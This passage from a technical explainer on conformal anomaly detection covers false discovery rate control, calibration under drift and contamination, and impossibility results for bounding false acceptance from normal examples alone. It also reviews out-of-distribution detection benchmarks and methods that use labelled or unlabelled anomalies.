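That result requires no assumption about the anomalies, so it doesn't guarantee that the procedure will find any. In the example of the bank's 1,000 payments, a perfect score would rank all ten frauds above every normal payment. Even with that score, if the false discovery rate limit is 20% and there are 99 calibration instances, no p-value can be below 0.01, and the procedure flags payments with a p-value of 0.01 only if there are at least 50 of them. There will be about 20, the ten frauds and roughly ten normal payments, so the procedure usually flags nothing and its false discovery rate is well within the limit. With 999 calibration instances, it would flag about twelve payments,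 including all ten frauds.

Bates and colleagues applied an isolation forest detector to seven standard real data sets with a limit of 20%. Normal instances made up 90% of each test set. They used a variant of the procedure that also estimates how many of the new instances are normal, and repeated the random split into training, calibration and test data many times. The table shows the false discovery rate reached in the worst tenth of splits and the average share of anomalies caught.

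| Data set | False discovery rate in the worst tenth, ordinary p-values | The same, calibration-conditional | Anomalies caught, ordinary p-values | The same, calibration-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 22.8% | 19.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| KDDCup99 | 23.0% | 16.8% | 75.4% | 68.4% |
| Credit card | 22.8% | 20.2% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| Digits | 26.6% | 17.3% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Mammography | 28.6% | 17.0% | 17.6% | 5.9% |
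| Cover | 29.7% | 14.8% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| ALOI | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Averaged over splits, the ordinary p-values gave an error rate between 18.7% and 20.2% on five of the data sets, 9.9% on Cover and 2.5% on ALOI. In the worst tenth of splits, they exceeded the 20% limit on six of the seven data sets, while the calibration-conditional p-values stayed at about 20% or below. The calibration-conditional p-values lost almost no detections on Shuttle, where the anomalies are easy to find, but more than three quarters of them on Digits.

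The results differ much more between data sets than between the two kinds of p-value. The same method with the same guarantee catches 98% of the anomalies on one data set and none on another. The false discovery rate is a share of the flagged instances only, so it doesn't count the anomalies that ALOI's detector missed. It also differs from the false-rejection rate. On Shuttle, the ordinary p-values gave an average false discovery rate of 19.6%, which corresponds to a false-rejection rate of roughly 2.7%.

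Current software gives similar results. Hennhöfer and colleagues ran the nonconform package on the Shuttle data set with 1,000 calibration instances and a 20% limit on the false discovery rate. The observed rate was 18%, and the package detected 99% of the anomalies. They present this single run on an easy data set as a demonstration. The package computes ordinary p-values by default and calibration-conditional ones as an option.

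### Some kinds of normal instance may always be rejected

The guarantee also averages over everything that counts as normal. Suppose 4% of a healthy pump's readings come from cold starts, when it runs roughly, and these readings all score higher than practically all others. A detector with a 5% limit can reject all the cold starts and about 1% of the rest. Its false-rejection rate is then 4% + 0.96 × 1%, or about 5%, so the guarantee still holds. A calibration-conditional p-value has the same limitation, because it accounts for the random draw of the calibration set but still averages over kinds of instance.

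This matters more when the rare examples are people. A detector trained on healthy patients could flag every healthy patient with unusual anatomy and still stay within its error limit, if such patients are rare enough.

The remedy is to calibrate each kind separately, which Araz and Spannowsky, among others, call *Mondrian* calibration. The detector then compares a cold start only with other cold starts. These are exchangeable with one another, so the proof applies to them and the 5% limit holds for cold starts on their own. The calibration set must now contain at least 19 cold starts, which takes about 475 readings to collect if 4% of readings are cold starts. The user also has to define the kinds beforehand and recognise which kind a new instance belongs to. The threshold for cold starts will be higher than the old one, so the detector will accept some faults during cold starts that it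 used to catch.

Some variables are continuous, or have too many values to calibrate each one separately. For these, *localised* p-values give more weight to calibration instances that resemble the new one in some chosen respect. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of bicycle rentals, which peak at around 8:00 and 18:00, so a count that is ordinary at 8:00 would be very odd at 3:00. An earlier localised method effectively used fewer calibration instances. Wu and colleagues compensate for this by also learning from the new, unlabelled instances, which they weight to allow for the anomalies among them.

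The methods were compared with a 20% limit on the false discovery rate. Each cell gives the measured false discovery rate, followed by the share of anomalies caught.

| Data and score | Ordinary p-values | Earlier localised p-values | Wu and colleagues' p-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles, prediction error | 14.5%, 25.8% | 23.8%, 39.3% | 15.8%, 57.3% |
| Bicycles, quantile score | 14.9%, 38.3% | 20.9%, 38.8% | 16.5%, 50.2% |
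| House prices, prediction error | 15.0%, 56.5% | 16.8%, 61.5% | 15.2%, 79.2% |
| House prices, quantile score | 13.3%, 52.9% | 15.3%, 52.0% | 14.0%, 64.2% |

The earlier localised method exceeds the limit on the bicycle data, which Wu and colleagues attribute to dependence between readings over time. Their own method stays below the limit and detects the most anomalies in all four rows.

The anomalies were rather convenient, however. For the bicycles, Wu and colleagues made them by adding a fixed amount for each hour to real counts, so a detector never had to detect a count that was too low. For the house prices, they trained a model on all the data and labelled the houses with the largest scores as anomalies, which favours detectors that use the same kind of score.

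Localisation also doesn't give a separate guarantee for each hour. Wu and colleagues prove that, averaged over all hours, a normal instance gets a p-value of at most t with probability at most t, as with ordinary p-values. The detector could still reject too many normal counts at 3:00 if it rejects few enough at noon.

### What happens when exchangeability fails

Exchangeability often fails in practice, both for ordinary reasons and because someone deliberately searches for instances the detector will accept. Araz and Spannowsky recommend checking the p-values of fresh instances known to be normal. These p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and if they aren't, something is wrong with the calibration.

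The effect on the two errors depends on how exchangeability fails. The table shows this for the earlier Gaussian example, with a large calibration set, α = 5%, and anomalies with mean 4.

| What went wrong | Acceptance region | False rejections | Anomalies accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.96 to 1.96 | 5% | 2% |
| Normal instances drifted to mean 1 | −1.96 to 1.96 | 17% | 2% |
| The same drift, repaired by weights | −2.65 to 2.65 | 5% | 9% |
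| Normal instances became half as spread out | −1.96 to 1.96 | 0.01% | 2% |
| 5% of the calibration set were anomalies | −2.76 to 2.76 | 0.6% | 11% |
| 10% of the calibration set were anomalies | −4.00 to 4.00 | 0.01% | 50% |

If drift makes normal instances stranger than they were at calibration, false rejections increase. If it makes them more regular, false rejections almost disappear, but the detector accepts a wider range of values than it needs to. In the fourth row, a freshly calibrated detector would accept only values between −0.98 and 0.98 and let through 0.1% of the anomalies instead of 2%.

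Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, use a bound that limits the damage from drift. Give the i-th calibration score a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, for example a smaller one the older it is. Then the false-rejection rate is at most

α + Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the scores would change if the new score and the i-th one swapped places. (The measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event.) Under exchangeability every dᵢ is zero and the old guarantee returns. The bound isn't tight. For the drift to mean 1 with equal weights it comes to more than 25%, when the true rate is 17%. The user also rarely knows the dᵢ, and small weights raise the floor on p to 1/(1 +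 Σ wᵢ).

Martinez Gil and colleagues therefore learn the weights as the data come in, adjusting them to spread recent p-values as evenly as possible. They tested this on seven collections of time series, using the errors of pretrained forecasting models as scores. With the Chronos model, the average false-rejection rate was 7.7%, compared with 11.1% for a fixed conformal calibration. The point-adjusted F1 score, which combines detection and precision, rose from 0.86 to 0.91. They used the true labels to help choose each threshold, as is common in such benchmarks, so the rates don't show how well a limit set in advance would have held. The results also varied widely between collections.

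A detector that recalibrates itself on unlabelled data will eventually classify a lasting fault as normal, which increases false acceptances. Martinez Gil and colleagues observe that their detector flags the start of an anomalous stretch and then quickly adapts to it. They count this as an advantage because it reduces the number of alarms, which is true if the operator has already seen the first alarm.

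Another option is to leave the detector alone and watch for drift. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe *conformal martingales*, which work like a gambler betting against exchangeability. The gambler starts with a stake of 1 unit and multiplies it after each instance by, for example, 1/(2√p). A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, and a p-value of 1 halves it. If the p-values are independent and evenly spread, the bet is fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 units is at most 1%. Reaching 100 units is therefore good evidence that something has changed, but a person has to find out whether the cause is harmless drift or a run of anomalies. With one fixed calibration set, the 1% isn't strictly guaranteed, because the p-values all depend on that set and so aren't independent.

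**Anomalies in the calibration set.** If the calibration set contains anomalies with high scores, they add to the count in the numerator of p. This raises the p-value of every instance that scores below them, so the detector rejects fewer instances. With 99 calibration instances, α = 5% and five such anomalies, the detector rejects only instances that score higher than at least one of the five. The false rejection rate stays well below its limit, so a user who checks only that error won't notice the problem. Only false acceptance gets worse. In the table, it rises from 2% to 11% when 5% of the calibration set is contaminated, and to 50% when 10% is.

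Low-scoring anomalies in the calibration set can raise the false-rejection rate, but only by a limited amount. Suppose a share π of the population that supplied the calibration set is anomalous. A new instance from that population is exchangeable with the calibration set, so the detector rejects it with probability at most α. Because a share 1−π of the population is normal, the false-rejection rate can't exceed α/(1−π). With 10% contamination, a 5% limit rises to at most 5.6%. No comparable bound exists for false acceptance, because the highest scores in the calibration set may all belong to anomalies.

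**A known shift.** Sometimes the user knows how the mix of normal instances has changed, or can estimate it. The pump may now run at high speed more often than it did during calibration, while healthy behaviour at each speed is the same as before. The density ratio w(x) is then how many times more probable a normal instance x is now than at calibration. The weighted p-value replaces the counts by sums of these ratios:

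p = (w(new) + sum of w over calibration instances that score at least as high) / (w(new) + sum of w over all calibration instances).

If the ratios are correct, a normal instance again gets a p-value of at most α with probability at most α. In the Gaussian table, weighting brings false rejections back from 17% to 5% by widening the acceptance region. The detector then accepts 9% of the anomalies instead of 2%, because weighting can't undo the shift of the normal instances toward the anomalies.

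Araz and Spannowsky found that exchangeability failed in a public particle physics data set. Physicists who look for a new particle search for a surplus of unusual events at one particular mass. They calibrate on events with neighbouring masses, where they expect only known processes. In this data set the learned score was correlated with mass, so ordinary events in the search region scored as more unusual than the calibration events. The p-values of these ordinary events were therefore too small, and the events alone produced an apparent surplus of about 46 standard deviations. Physicists usually claim a discovery at five. Weighting removed the apparent surplus without labels and without retraining the detector.

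Weights help only where the old and new normal instances overlap. If a few calibration instances carry most of the weight, the p-values become coarse and unstable. By the usual rule of thumb, 1,000 weighted calibration instances are equivalent to about 370 unweighted ones after the drift to mean 1, and to less than one after a drift to mean 3. Hennhöfer and colleagues point out that if the pump starts to run in a way that never occurred during calibration, there are no relevant instances to reweight. The detector will score the readings as unusual whether or not the pump is healthy, and the calibration data can't distinguish the two cases.

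## Why normal examples give no bound on accepted anomalies

Even calibration data that covered everything a healthy pump can do would not give the user a limit on false acceptance. The proof takes a few lines and assumes only that the detector keeps false rejections at or below α. Better records would solve a different problem, which is how to judge a pump that runs in a way the current data don't cover.

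### The argument step by step

1. Every training instance comes from P0, so the training data have the same distribution whatever the anomaly distribution P1 is.
2. The acceptance region A holds at least 1−α of P0. With α at 5%, that is at least 95% of the normal instances, so A can't be empty.
3. P1 may lie wholly inside A, since nobody has assumed anything about P1.
4. If it does, the detector accepts every anomaly. The worst-case false-acceptance rate of any fixed acceptance region is therefore 1.

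Because of step 1, a better training method can't solve the problem. Suppose two factories have identical pumps that fail in different ways. In one, worn bearings make the pump shake, while in the other, a blockage keeps the vibration very close to its usual average. Both engineers record only healthy readings, so their records don't distinguish the two factories, and the same training method will give them equivalent detectors. Any limit on false acceptance that one engineer could prove from the records would therefore have to hold in every factory with the same healthy pumps, however those pumps fail.

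Step 3 picks the anomalies after the detector is finished, but the result hardly changes if P1 is fixed before training. Fixing it first is more realistic for faults such as bearing wear, which don't depend on the detector's acceptance region. Suppose P1 is the same distribution as P0. For example, a thief with a stolen card might buy the same groceries in the same shops as its owner. Any detector accepts the thief's payments at the same rate as the owner's, which is at least 95%. Fixing P1 first therefore lowers the worst-case acceptance rate for anomalies from 100% to 95% at best, which is no use to the bank.

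No detector could separate these payments from normal ones, so they aren't anomalies in any sense relevant to detection. But a user who has seen only normal instances can't tell whether their anomalies are like this.

### How overlap limits both errors

Most anomalies are neither identical to normal instances nor completely different from them. For the cases in between, there is a general inequality:

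false-rejection rate + false-acceptance rate ≥ 1 − TV(P0, P1).

TV is the total variation distance, which also appears in the bound on the damage from drift. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If both have densities, 1 − TV is the area under both curves at once.

The false-rejection rate is 1 − P0(A) and the false-acceptance rate is P1(A), so their sum is 1 − [P0(A) − P1(A)]. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that P0 and P1 assign to any event, so the bracketed difference can't exceed it, which proves the inequality.

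In the Gaussian example, the inequality gives the following limits.

| Anomalies | TV distance | Lowest possible sum of the two errors | Accepted by the best rule at 5% false rejections | Accepted by the interval −1.96 to 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 4 | 0.95 | 5% | 0.9% | 2% |
| Mean 1 | 0.38 | 62% | 74% | 83% |
| Packed around 0 | 0.80 | 20% | 53% | practically 100% |
| Same distribution as P0 | 0 | 100% | 95% | 95% |

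The sum of the two error rates is lowest when the detector rejects wherever P1 has a higher density than P0. For the anomalies with mean 4, it rejects everything above 2, and each error rate is about 2.3%. But this rule may reject more normal instances than the user allows.

The packed anomalies are farther from P0 than the anomalies with mean 1 are, yet the ordinary interval accepts nearly all of them. Keeping both errors at 5% requires a distance of at least 0.9, but a large distance only means that some good rule exists. To find that rule, the learner has to know where the two distributions differ. Normal instances provide no information about where they differ or how large the distance is.

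### A learner who knows the source distribution exactly

Even unlimited data on normal examples would not bound the number of accepted anomalies. El-Yaniv and Nisenson (2006) studied a learner who knows P0 exactly in *Optimal Single-Class Classification Strategies*. They treated novelty detection as a game in which an adversary chooses the anomaly distribution, and developed the analysis further in *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (2010). One of their motivating examples is an intruder who watches how legitimate users behave and then copies their most common behaviour.

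The game has N possible instances, and instance i has probability pᵢ > 0 under P0. The learner chooses a probability r(i) of rejecting each instance i. A deterministic rule is the special case in which every r(i) is 0 or 1. The adversary sees the rule and then chooses the probability qᵢ that an anomaly is instance i. The false-rejection rate, Σ pᵢr(i), must not exceed α, and the learner catches a share Σ qᵢr(i) of the anomalies.

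Let m be the smallest of the r(i). The false-rejection rate is a weighted average of the r(i), and an average can't be lower than its smallest term, so

m ≤ Σ pᵢr(i) ≤ α.

The adversary now makes every anomaly an instance whose rejection probability is m. The learner rejects a fraction m of these anomalies, which is at most α, so it accepts at least 1−α of them. Therefore, no rule can guarantee a false-acceptance rate below 1−α.

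The learner can reach that figure by rejecting every instance with probability α without looking at it. With α at 5%, it rejects 5% of normal instances and 5% of anomalies, whatever the adversary does. A deterministic rule does worse, and El-Yaniv and Nisenson conclude that "absolutely nothing can be achieved" in this case. The rule must accept at least one instance, since otherwise it would reject all normal ones, and the adversary can send that instance every time.

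They also compare the game to an investment. Always rejecting instance i costs pᵢ from a budget of α and returns qᵢ. A learner who knew the qᵢ would buy the instances with the highest return per unit cost, as the Neyman–Pearson rule does. A learner who must invest before the adversary sets the returns can buy the same fraction of every instance, which guarantees a return equal to the amount spent.

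More normal data can't improve on this guarantee. A learner who knows P0 can generate as many normal instances as they like and run any training method on them. If a method trained on a million normal instances could guarantee accepting less than a fraction 1−α of anomalies, this learner could use it to get the same guarantee, which the proof shows is impossible.

Keeping the rule secret doesn't help either, because an adversary who knows P0 can send anomalies distributed exactly like P0, and every permitted rule will accept at least 1−α of them.

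The user can still guarantee a low false-acceptance rate by allowing a high false-rejection rate. El-Yaniv and Nisenson also analyse this reversed problem, in which the user limits false acceptances and then minimises false rejections. Against an unrestricted adversary, the rejection probability r(i) must then be high for every instance, even the most ordinary. A cooking robot that knows nothing about forbidden ingredients would have to refuse at least 99% of good food to guarantee that it accepts at most 1% of forbidden ingredients.

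### What a restriction on the adversary achieves

The learner can do better if the anomalies can't resemble the normal instances too closely. El-Yaniv and Nisenson require the adversary to keep a minimum distance Λ from P0. Their main measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/pᵢ),

which is large if the adversary often sends instances that are rare among normal ones. The order of the two distributions matters. If P0 and P1 swapped places in the formula, the adversary could satisfy any minimum by making one normal instance extremely rare among the anomalies, and otherwise play as before.

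Under this restriction, they prove that the adversary never needs more than two different instances, one rare enough to provide the required distance and one common instance that the learner seldom rejects. This limits the number of attacks to consider, so the learner can find the best rule with a linear program, a standard calculation that maximises a quantity subject to linear constraints. They found no general formula for the resulting error.

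For example, suppose a meter has ten common readings, each with probability 9.5% under P0, and ten rare ones, each with probability 0.5%. Let Λ be 5. An adversary who sends only common readings reaches a distance of at most 3.4, which is below Λ, so they have to include rare ones. If the learner concentrates on the rare readings, the adversary's best reply is to send one rare reading about 61% of the time and one common reading otherwise. The table gives the worst-case share of anomalies that each kind of rule accepts.

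| False-rejection limit | Biased coin | Best deterministic rule | Best randomised rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 100% | 88% |
| 2% | 98% | 100% | 76% |
| 4% | 96% | 100% | 52% |
| 5% | 95% | 39% | 39% |

With a limit of 4%, a deterministic rule can reject only eight of the ten rare readings, and the adversary sends one of the other two. A randomised rule can reject each rare reading with probability 80%, so it catches 80% of the 61%, or about 48% of the anomalies. With a limit of 5%, the learner can reject all ten rare readings every time, so randomising does not help.

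El-Yaniv and Nisenson found the same pattern in simulations with 50 possible instances and α at 5%. They drew 50 source distributions at random for each value of Λ, once with arbitrary probabilities and once with roughly Gaussian ones. Neither randomised nor deterministic rules worked when Λ was small. As Λ grew, the randomised rules had clearly lower worst-case errors, until Λ was large enough for the deterministic rules to match them.

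Requiring anomalies to be a minimum distance from P0 sometimes doesn't reduce the error. If no instance has a probability above 2^(−Λ) under P0, the adversary can send any single instance every time and still be far enough away, so it can play the unrestricted game. This is always true when all normal instances are equally probable, however many there are. El-Yaniv and Nisenson also give a less obvious case, with sixteen instances at 5% each and one at 20%. With Λ = 3, the adversary can't send only the common instance, but the linear program still returned the biased coin. Changing α from 0.1% to 99.9% made no apparent difference, and raising Λ to 3.2 didn't reduce the error either.

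They also justify rejecting the rarest instances without assuming that anomalies are evenly spread. Among deterministic rules, this policy is the best in the worst case if the adversary has enough freedom. Roughly, an adversary who can send a common instance more often than a rarer one must also be able to do the opposite. Without that condition, the policy may not be the best. Suppose three instances have probabilities of 6%, 9% and 85% under P0, and 1%, 2% and 97% among the anomalies. With α at 10%, a deterministic rule can reject the first or the second but not both. Rejecting the first, which is the rarest, catches 1% of the anomalies, while rejecting the second catches 2%. Against an unrestricted adversary, every deterministic rule accepts 100% of the anomalies in the worst case, so the policy is the best only in the sense that it ties with all the others.

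The learner must know Λ to use any of these better guarantees, but El-Yaniv and Nisenson acknowledge that Λ is unknown in a pure one-class problem. Similarly, Blanchard and colleagues write that if the unlabelled sample happens to contain no anomalies, the only way to make progress is to assume something about P1.

### Anomalies that never overlap with normal instances

In many applications, the worst case seems impossible by definition. A cat is never a vegetable, for example, so the anomalies lie outside the support of P0, where normal instances never occur. The total variation distance is then 1, and the inequality allows both errors to be zero. A learner who knows P0 exactly can achieve this by rejecting everything outside the support.

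The only information a learner gets from a sample is which instances have appeared so far. Suppose there are two million items with arbitrary codes that reveal nothing about them. A random half of the items are normal, and the other million are anomalies. P0 is uniform over the normal items, and P1 is uniform over the anomalies. The learner receives 10,000 independent draws from P0 and has to accept 95% of normal instances.

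Some items will turn up more than once, so the learner will see about 9,950 different ones. It can safely accept all of these, but they make up about 1% of the normal items. About 1,990,050 items remain, of which 990,050 are normal and a million are anomalies. Nothing in the training data distinguishes these remaining items from one another, so each has about a 49.75% chance of being normal.

Whichever unseen items the rule accepts, they will therefore contain, on average, the same share of the unseen normal items as of the anomalies. Call this share a. To accept 95% of all normal instances, the rule needs

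0.00995 + 0.99005 × a = 0.95,

which gives a = 0.9495. The rule accepts 94.95% of the anomalies on average, compared with 95% for the biased coin. The 10,000 examples have reduced false acceptance by a twentieth of a percentage point. Since 94.95% is an average over all the ways to choose the normal half, at least one of those choices gives a rate at least that high, so no such rule can guarantee less.

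More normal data do help here, unlike in the game, but only because the learner can memorise the items.

| Draws from P0 | Share of normal items seen | Anomalies accepted at 5% false rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 94.95% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 94.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 86% |
| 2,000,000 | 86% | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% | 0% |

After three million draws, the learner has seen just over 95% of the normal items and can reject everything else. Most problems are much too large for this. There are about 10¹²⁰ possible black-and-white pictures of 20 by 20 pixels, and no training set will contain more than a tiny fraction of them. A detector for such pictures has to classify ones it has never seen, so it must assume that normal pictures have something in common.

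For example, if the user knew that the normal items had consecutive serial numbers, 10,000 draws would locate the two ends of the range quite precisely. The guarantee would then depend on knowing the form of the concept as well as on the draws. Knowing only that normal instances and anomalies don't overlap is not enough to give a guarantee.

### How many anomalies real detectors accept

Photographs don't have randomly assigned codes, and most anomalies aren't designed to pass as normal. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) also prove several impossibility theorems, but they note that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice. So it is fair to ask how detectors perform on anomalies that weren't designed to defeat them.

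Image-recognition researchers set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of the normal images, then measure the share of anomalies it also accepts. They call this false-acceptance rate FPR95, for "false-positive rate", where "positive" means normal, as in concept learning. The biased coin would have an FPR95 of 95%.

*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports it for detectors whose normal instances come from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of thing, such as cats, ships and lorries. The anomalies come from six other collections. *OODD* (2025) uses the same six and classes the first two as near to the training data and the other four as far. The table gives the results for three of the methods, which all start from a network trained to recognise the ten kinds but calculate the score differently.

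| Anomalies | Distance from the training data | ViM | OpenMax | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs of 100 other kinds of thing) | near | 49% | 48% | 77% |
| Tiny ImageNet (small photographs of 200 kinds) | near | 40% | 39% | 75% |
| Places365 (scenes) | far | 41% | 39% | 70% |
| Textures (surface patterns) | far | 21% | 32% | 68% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | far | 19% | 25% | 69% |
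| MNIST (handwritten digits) | far | 18% | 23% | 24% |

All of these figures are well below 95%, so the structure of real images helps a lot. On average, ViM accepts about 45% of the near anomalies and 25% of the far ones. These detectors also have more information than the learner in El-Yaniv and Nisenson's game, because their networks learned from images labeled with one of the ten kinds.

The false-rejection rate is 5% throughout, while ViM's false-acceptance rate ranges from 18% to 49%. The distinction between near and far anomalies only roughly predicts how many are accepted. ViM accepts a slightly higher share of scenes, which count as far, than of Tiny ImageNet images, which count as near. ODIN accepts 24% of handwritten digits but 69% of house numbers, although both are images of digits and count as far. The ranking of the methods also depends on the anomalies. ViM is better than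 OpenMax on textures and both kinds of digit, and slightly worse on the other three collections.

A harder test comes from labelling mistakes. ImageNet-1k has 1,000 classes of object, but some of its 50,000 validation images show none of them. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) looked for anomalies among the 2,597 images to which an earlier relabelling project had assigned no class. Two annotators examined each image using a language model's description and a reverse image search, and a third joined them if they disagreed. They found 655 images that clearly showed something outside the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, but was originally labelled an electric ray. In 358 of the 655, the object is a close relative of the class on the original label, such as a different breed.

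Rozumnyi and colleagues combined eight image classifiers with 21 scoring methods. Even with its best scoring method, each classifier accepted between 64.4% and 80.2% of anomalies. They also tested systems that match images to written descriptions, and no combination in the study accepted fewer than 51%. One of the strongest classifiers accepted anomalies 3.8 times as often as it did on NINCO, an earlier collection of anomalies whose compilers also checked every image.

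These anomalies are harder than average because each had already misled the people who first labelled the collection. They aren't worst-case anomalies, though, since nobody chose them to fool a detector. They got into the collection through ordinary mistakes, and a company that gathers its own photographs can expect to make similar ones. The figures may even overstate the detectors' performance somewhat, because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best of the 21 scores for each classifier using the results on the anomalies. A user with only normal images would have to choose a score without those results.

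## Bounds that become possible with information about the anomalies

Rozumnyi and colleagues could measure false acceptance because annotators had identified 655 anomalies by hand. Identified anomalies and some weaker kinds of evidence can also support a bound on future false acceptance. The table lists evidence about the anomaly distribution P1 from most to least direct.

| What the user has besides normal instances | What the user can bound | Future anomalies covered |
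|---|---|---|
| Labelled anomalies | False acceptance, at a level chosen in advance | Those from the same distribution as the labelled ones |
| An unlabelled sample that contains anomalies, and an upper limit on their share | False acceptance, at a level chosen in advance | Those from the same distribution as the anomalies in the sample |
| The same sample, with the share unknown | How far false acceptance exceeds the lowest rate possible | The same |
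| A list of the distributions that are possible | Overall error, for some lists | Those on the list |

### Calibrating on labelled anomalies

Suppose an engineer has records of 99 pump faults that were not used to train the score. She can run the conformal test with the roles exchanged. For each new reading, she counts the recorded faults that score as low or lower, adds 1 and divides by 100. The detector accepts the reading as healthy only if the result is at most β, the highest false acceptance rate she allows. With β at 5%, it accepts a reading only if at most four of the 99 faults score as low or lower.

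The earlier proof also holds with faults in place of healthy readings. If a new fault is exchangeable with the recorded ones, the detector accepts it with probability at most 5%. The rank method can also be applied to faults, but it needs at least 59 recorded faults to limit the acceptance rate for new ones to 5% with 95% confidence. With exactly 59, the detector accepts only readings that score below all of them.

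The false rejection rate now depends on the quality of the score. The table shows this for the Gaussian example, with a large set of labelled anomalies and a 5% limit on false acceptance.

| Anomalies | Score | The detector accepts | Normal instances rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 4 | distance from 0 | −2.36 to 2.36 | 1.9% |
| Mean 1 | distance from 0 | −0.10 to 0.10 | 92% |
| Packed around 0 | distance from 0 | −0.006 to 0.006 | 99.5% |
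| Packed around 0 | closeness to 0 | values beyond ±0.196 | 16% |

The last two rows have the same anomalies and the same limit. A user who notices that the recorded faults cluster around 0 can reverse the score, which makes the detector far more useful. So labelled anomalies can help a user choose a good score as well as set a threshold with a guarantee. The same anomalies can't safely be used for both, for the same reason that normal training instances can't also be used for calibration.

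*PAC-Wrap*, by Li, Ji and colleagues (2022), is an early method that limits both errors. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the error is small with high confidence.) The method applies the binomial calculation from the rank method twice, once to normal instances and once to labelled anomalies. The first calculation gives the lowest threshold that keeps false rejections within their limit, and the second gives the highest threshold that keeps false acceptances within theirs.

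If the first threshold is below the second, any threshold between them satisfies both limits. For the anomalies with mean 4, the two are 1.96 and 2.36, so such a threshold exists. For the anomalies with mean 1, they are 1.96 and 0.10, so no single threshold satisfies both limits. The detector can then abstain on every score between the two, but in this example it would leave about 87% of normal instances undecided. Otherwise the user has to find a better scoring function or relax the limits.

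Li and colleagues had to relax the limits when they tried the method on DevNet, a detector that learns its score from many normal instances and a few labelled anomalies. They started with a 5% limit on each error and raised both limits ten percentage points at a time until a single threshold could satisfy them.

| Data set | What counts as an anomaly | Final limit on both errors | Measured error rates |
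|---|---|---|---|
| Celeba | bald celebrities | 15% | 10% and 12% |
| Census | people with high incomes | 25% | 20% and 23% |
| Campaign | customers who accept a bank's offer | 35% | 26% and 27% |

Strictly, the proof covers only limits fixed in advance, so a user who tries four limits on the same calibration data should run each at a quarter of the allowed failure probability δ.

In the same experiment, DevNet used labelled anomalies only in training. Its original threshold misclassified almost none of one class in the campaign data and 99.8% of the other. The paper's table labels the second class as normal, but the reported overall error rates fit only if those two columns are swapped. If they are, DevNet accepted nearly all the anomalies despite having trained on some. Most methods that learn from a few labelled anomalies are likewise designed to improve detection and come with no guarantee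 on the error rate. They may well do so, but the user needs held-out anomalies to find out.

Li and colleagues credit Lei (2014) with an earlier guarantee on both errors, which holds on average over calibration sets. They compared Lei's method with PAC-Wrap on handwritten digits, with 0, 6 and 9 as normal, 8 as the anomaly, and 170 eights in the calibration set. Over 300 trials, Lei's method averaged 5.1% false acceptances but exceeded the 5% limit in more than half of the trials. PAC-Wrap averaged 2.0% and almost never exceeded the limit, but 34% of test images fell between its two thresholds, compared with 22% for Lei's method.

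Fifty-nine labelled anomalies can be hard to obtain. Li and colleagues had only 30 to 40 for data from NASA spacecraft, so they started with limits of 10% at 90% confidence. The final limits on the channels they report were 40–50%, little better than chance.

### Learning from an unlabelled mixture

Collecting anomalies is often easier than recognising them. A bank's payments from last month will include some frauds, even if nobody knows which payments they are. Call the share of anomalies in such a contaminated sample π. The sample then comes from the mixture

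M = (1−π)P0 + πP1.

Blanchard and colleagues show that a learner can treat the contaminated sample as if it consisted entirely of anomalies, and look for the Neyman–Pearson rule that separates it from the normal instances. This sounds wrong, since most of the sample may be normal, but it leads to the same rules. Dividing the density of M by that of P0 gives

m(x)/p0(x) = (1−π) + π · p1(x)/p0(x).

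The right-hand side rises with p1(x)/p0(x) if π is above zero, so both ratios put the instances in the same order. Rejecting the highest 5% of P0 by either ratio therefore rejects the same instances, and the learner doesn't need to know π.

Comparing a contaminated sample with normal instances can reveal anomalies that no detector trained on normal instances alone would target. For example, about 5% of normal instances fall between −0.063 and 0.063, but with the anomalies packed around 0 and π at 10%, 9.2% of the contaminated sample does. A learner with enough data will detect the excess and reject that interval. A single reading of 0.01 looks ordinary, so these anomalies can be detected only from the number of readings near 0.

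The cost appears when the learner's rule is slightly worse than the best one. An acceptance region A accepts a share

M(A) = (1−π)P0(A) + πP1(A)

of the mixture. If P0(A) stays at 95%, a change of one percentage point in P1(A) changes M(A) by only π of a point. Turned round, an excess of 0.2 points on the mixture is an excess of 2 points on the anomalies when π is 10%, and of 20 points when π is 1%. Blanchard and colleagues prove the general version. If the rule's false-rejection rate exceeds α by at most ε, then

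excess on anomalies ≤ (1/π) · [excess on the mixture + (1−π)ε].

The second term is there because a rule can look better on the mixture by rejecting more normal instances. Sampling errors shrink roughly with the square root of the sample size, so making π ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as much data for the same accuracy. The finite-sample theorem does not specify its constants, so it gives this rate but not the sample size needed.

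Even with unlimited data, the learner only reaches the lowest false-acceptance rate possible at the chosen α. For the anomalies with mean 1, that rate is still 74% because they overlap so much with the normal instances.

To allow for the possibility that π is zero, Blanchard and colleagues propose adding a small proportion of artificial anomalies to the sample, spread evenly over the possible range. If the sample contains no real anomalies, the learner then falls back on the usual rule of rejecting where normal instances are rare. If it contains enough real ones, they outweigh the artificial ones. The proportion is a compromise, because a small one makes the first case harder to learn and a large one distorts the second.

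### Why the share of anomalies matters

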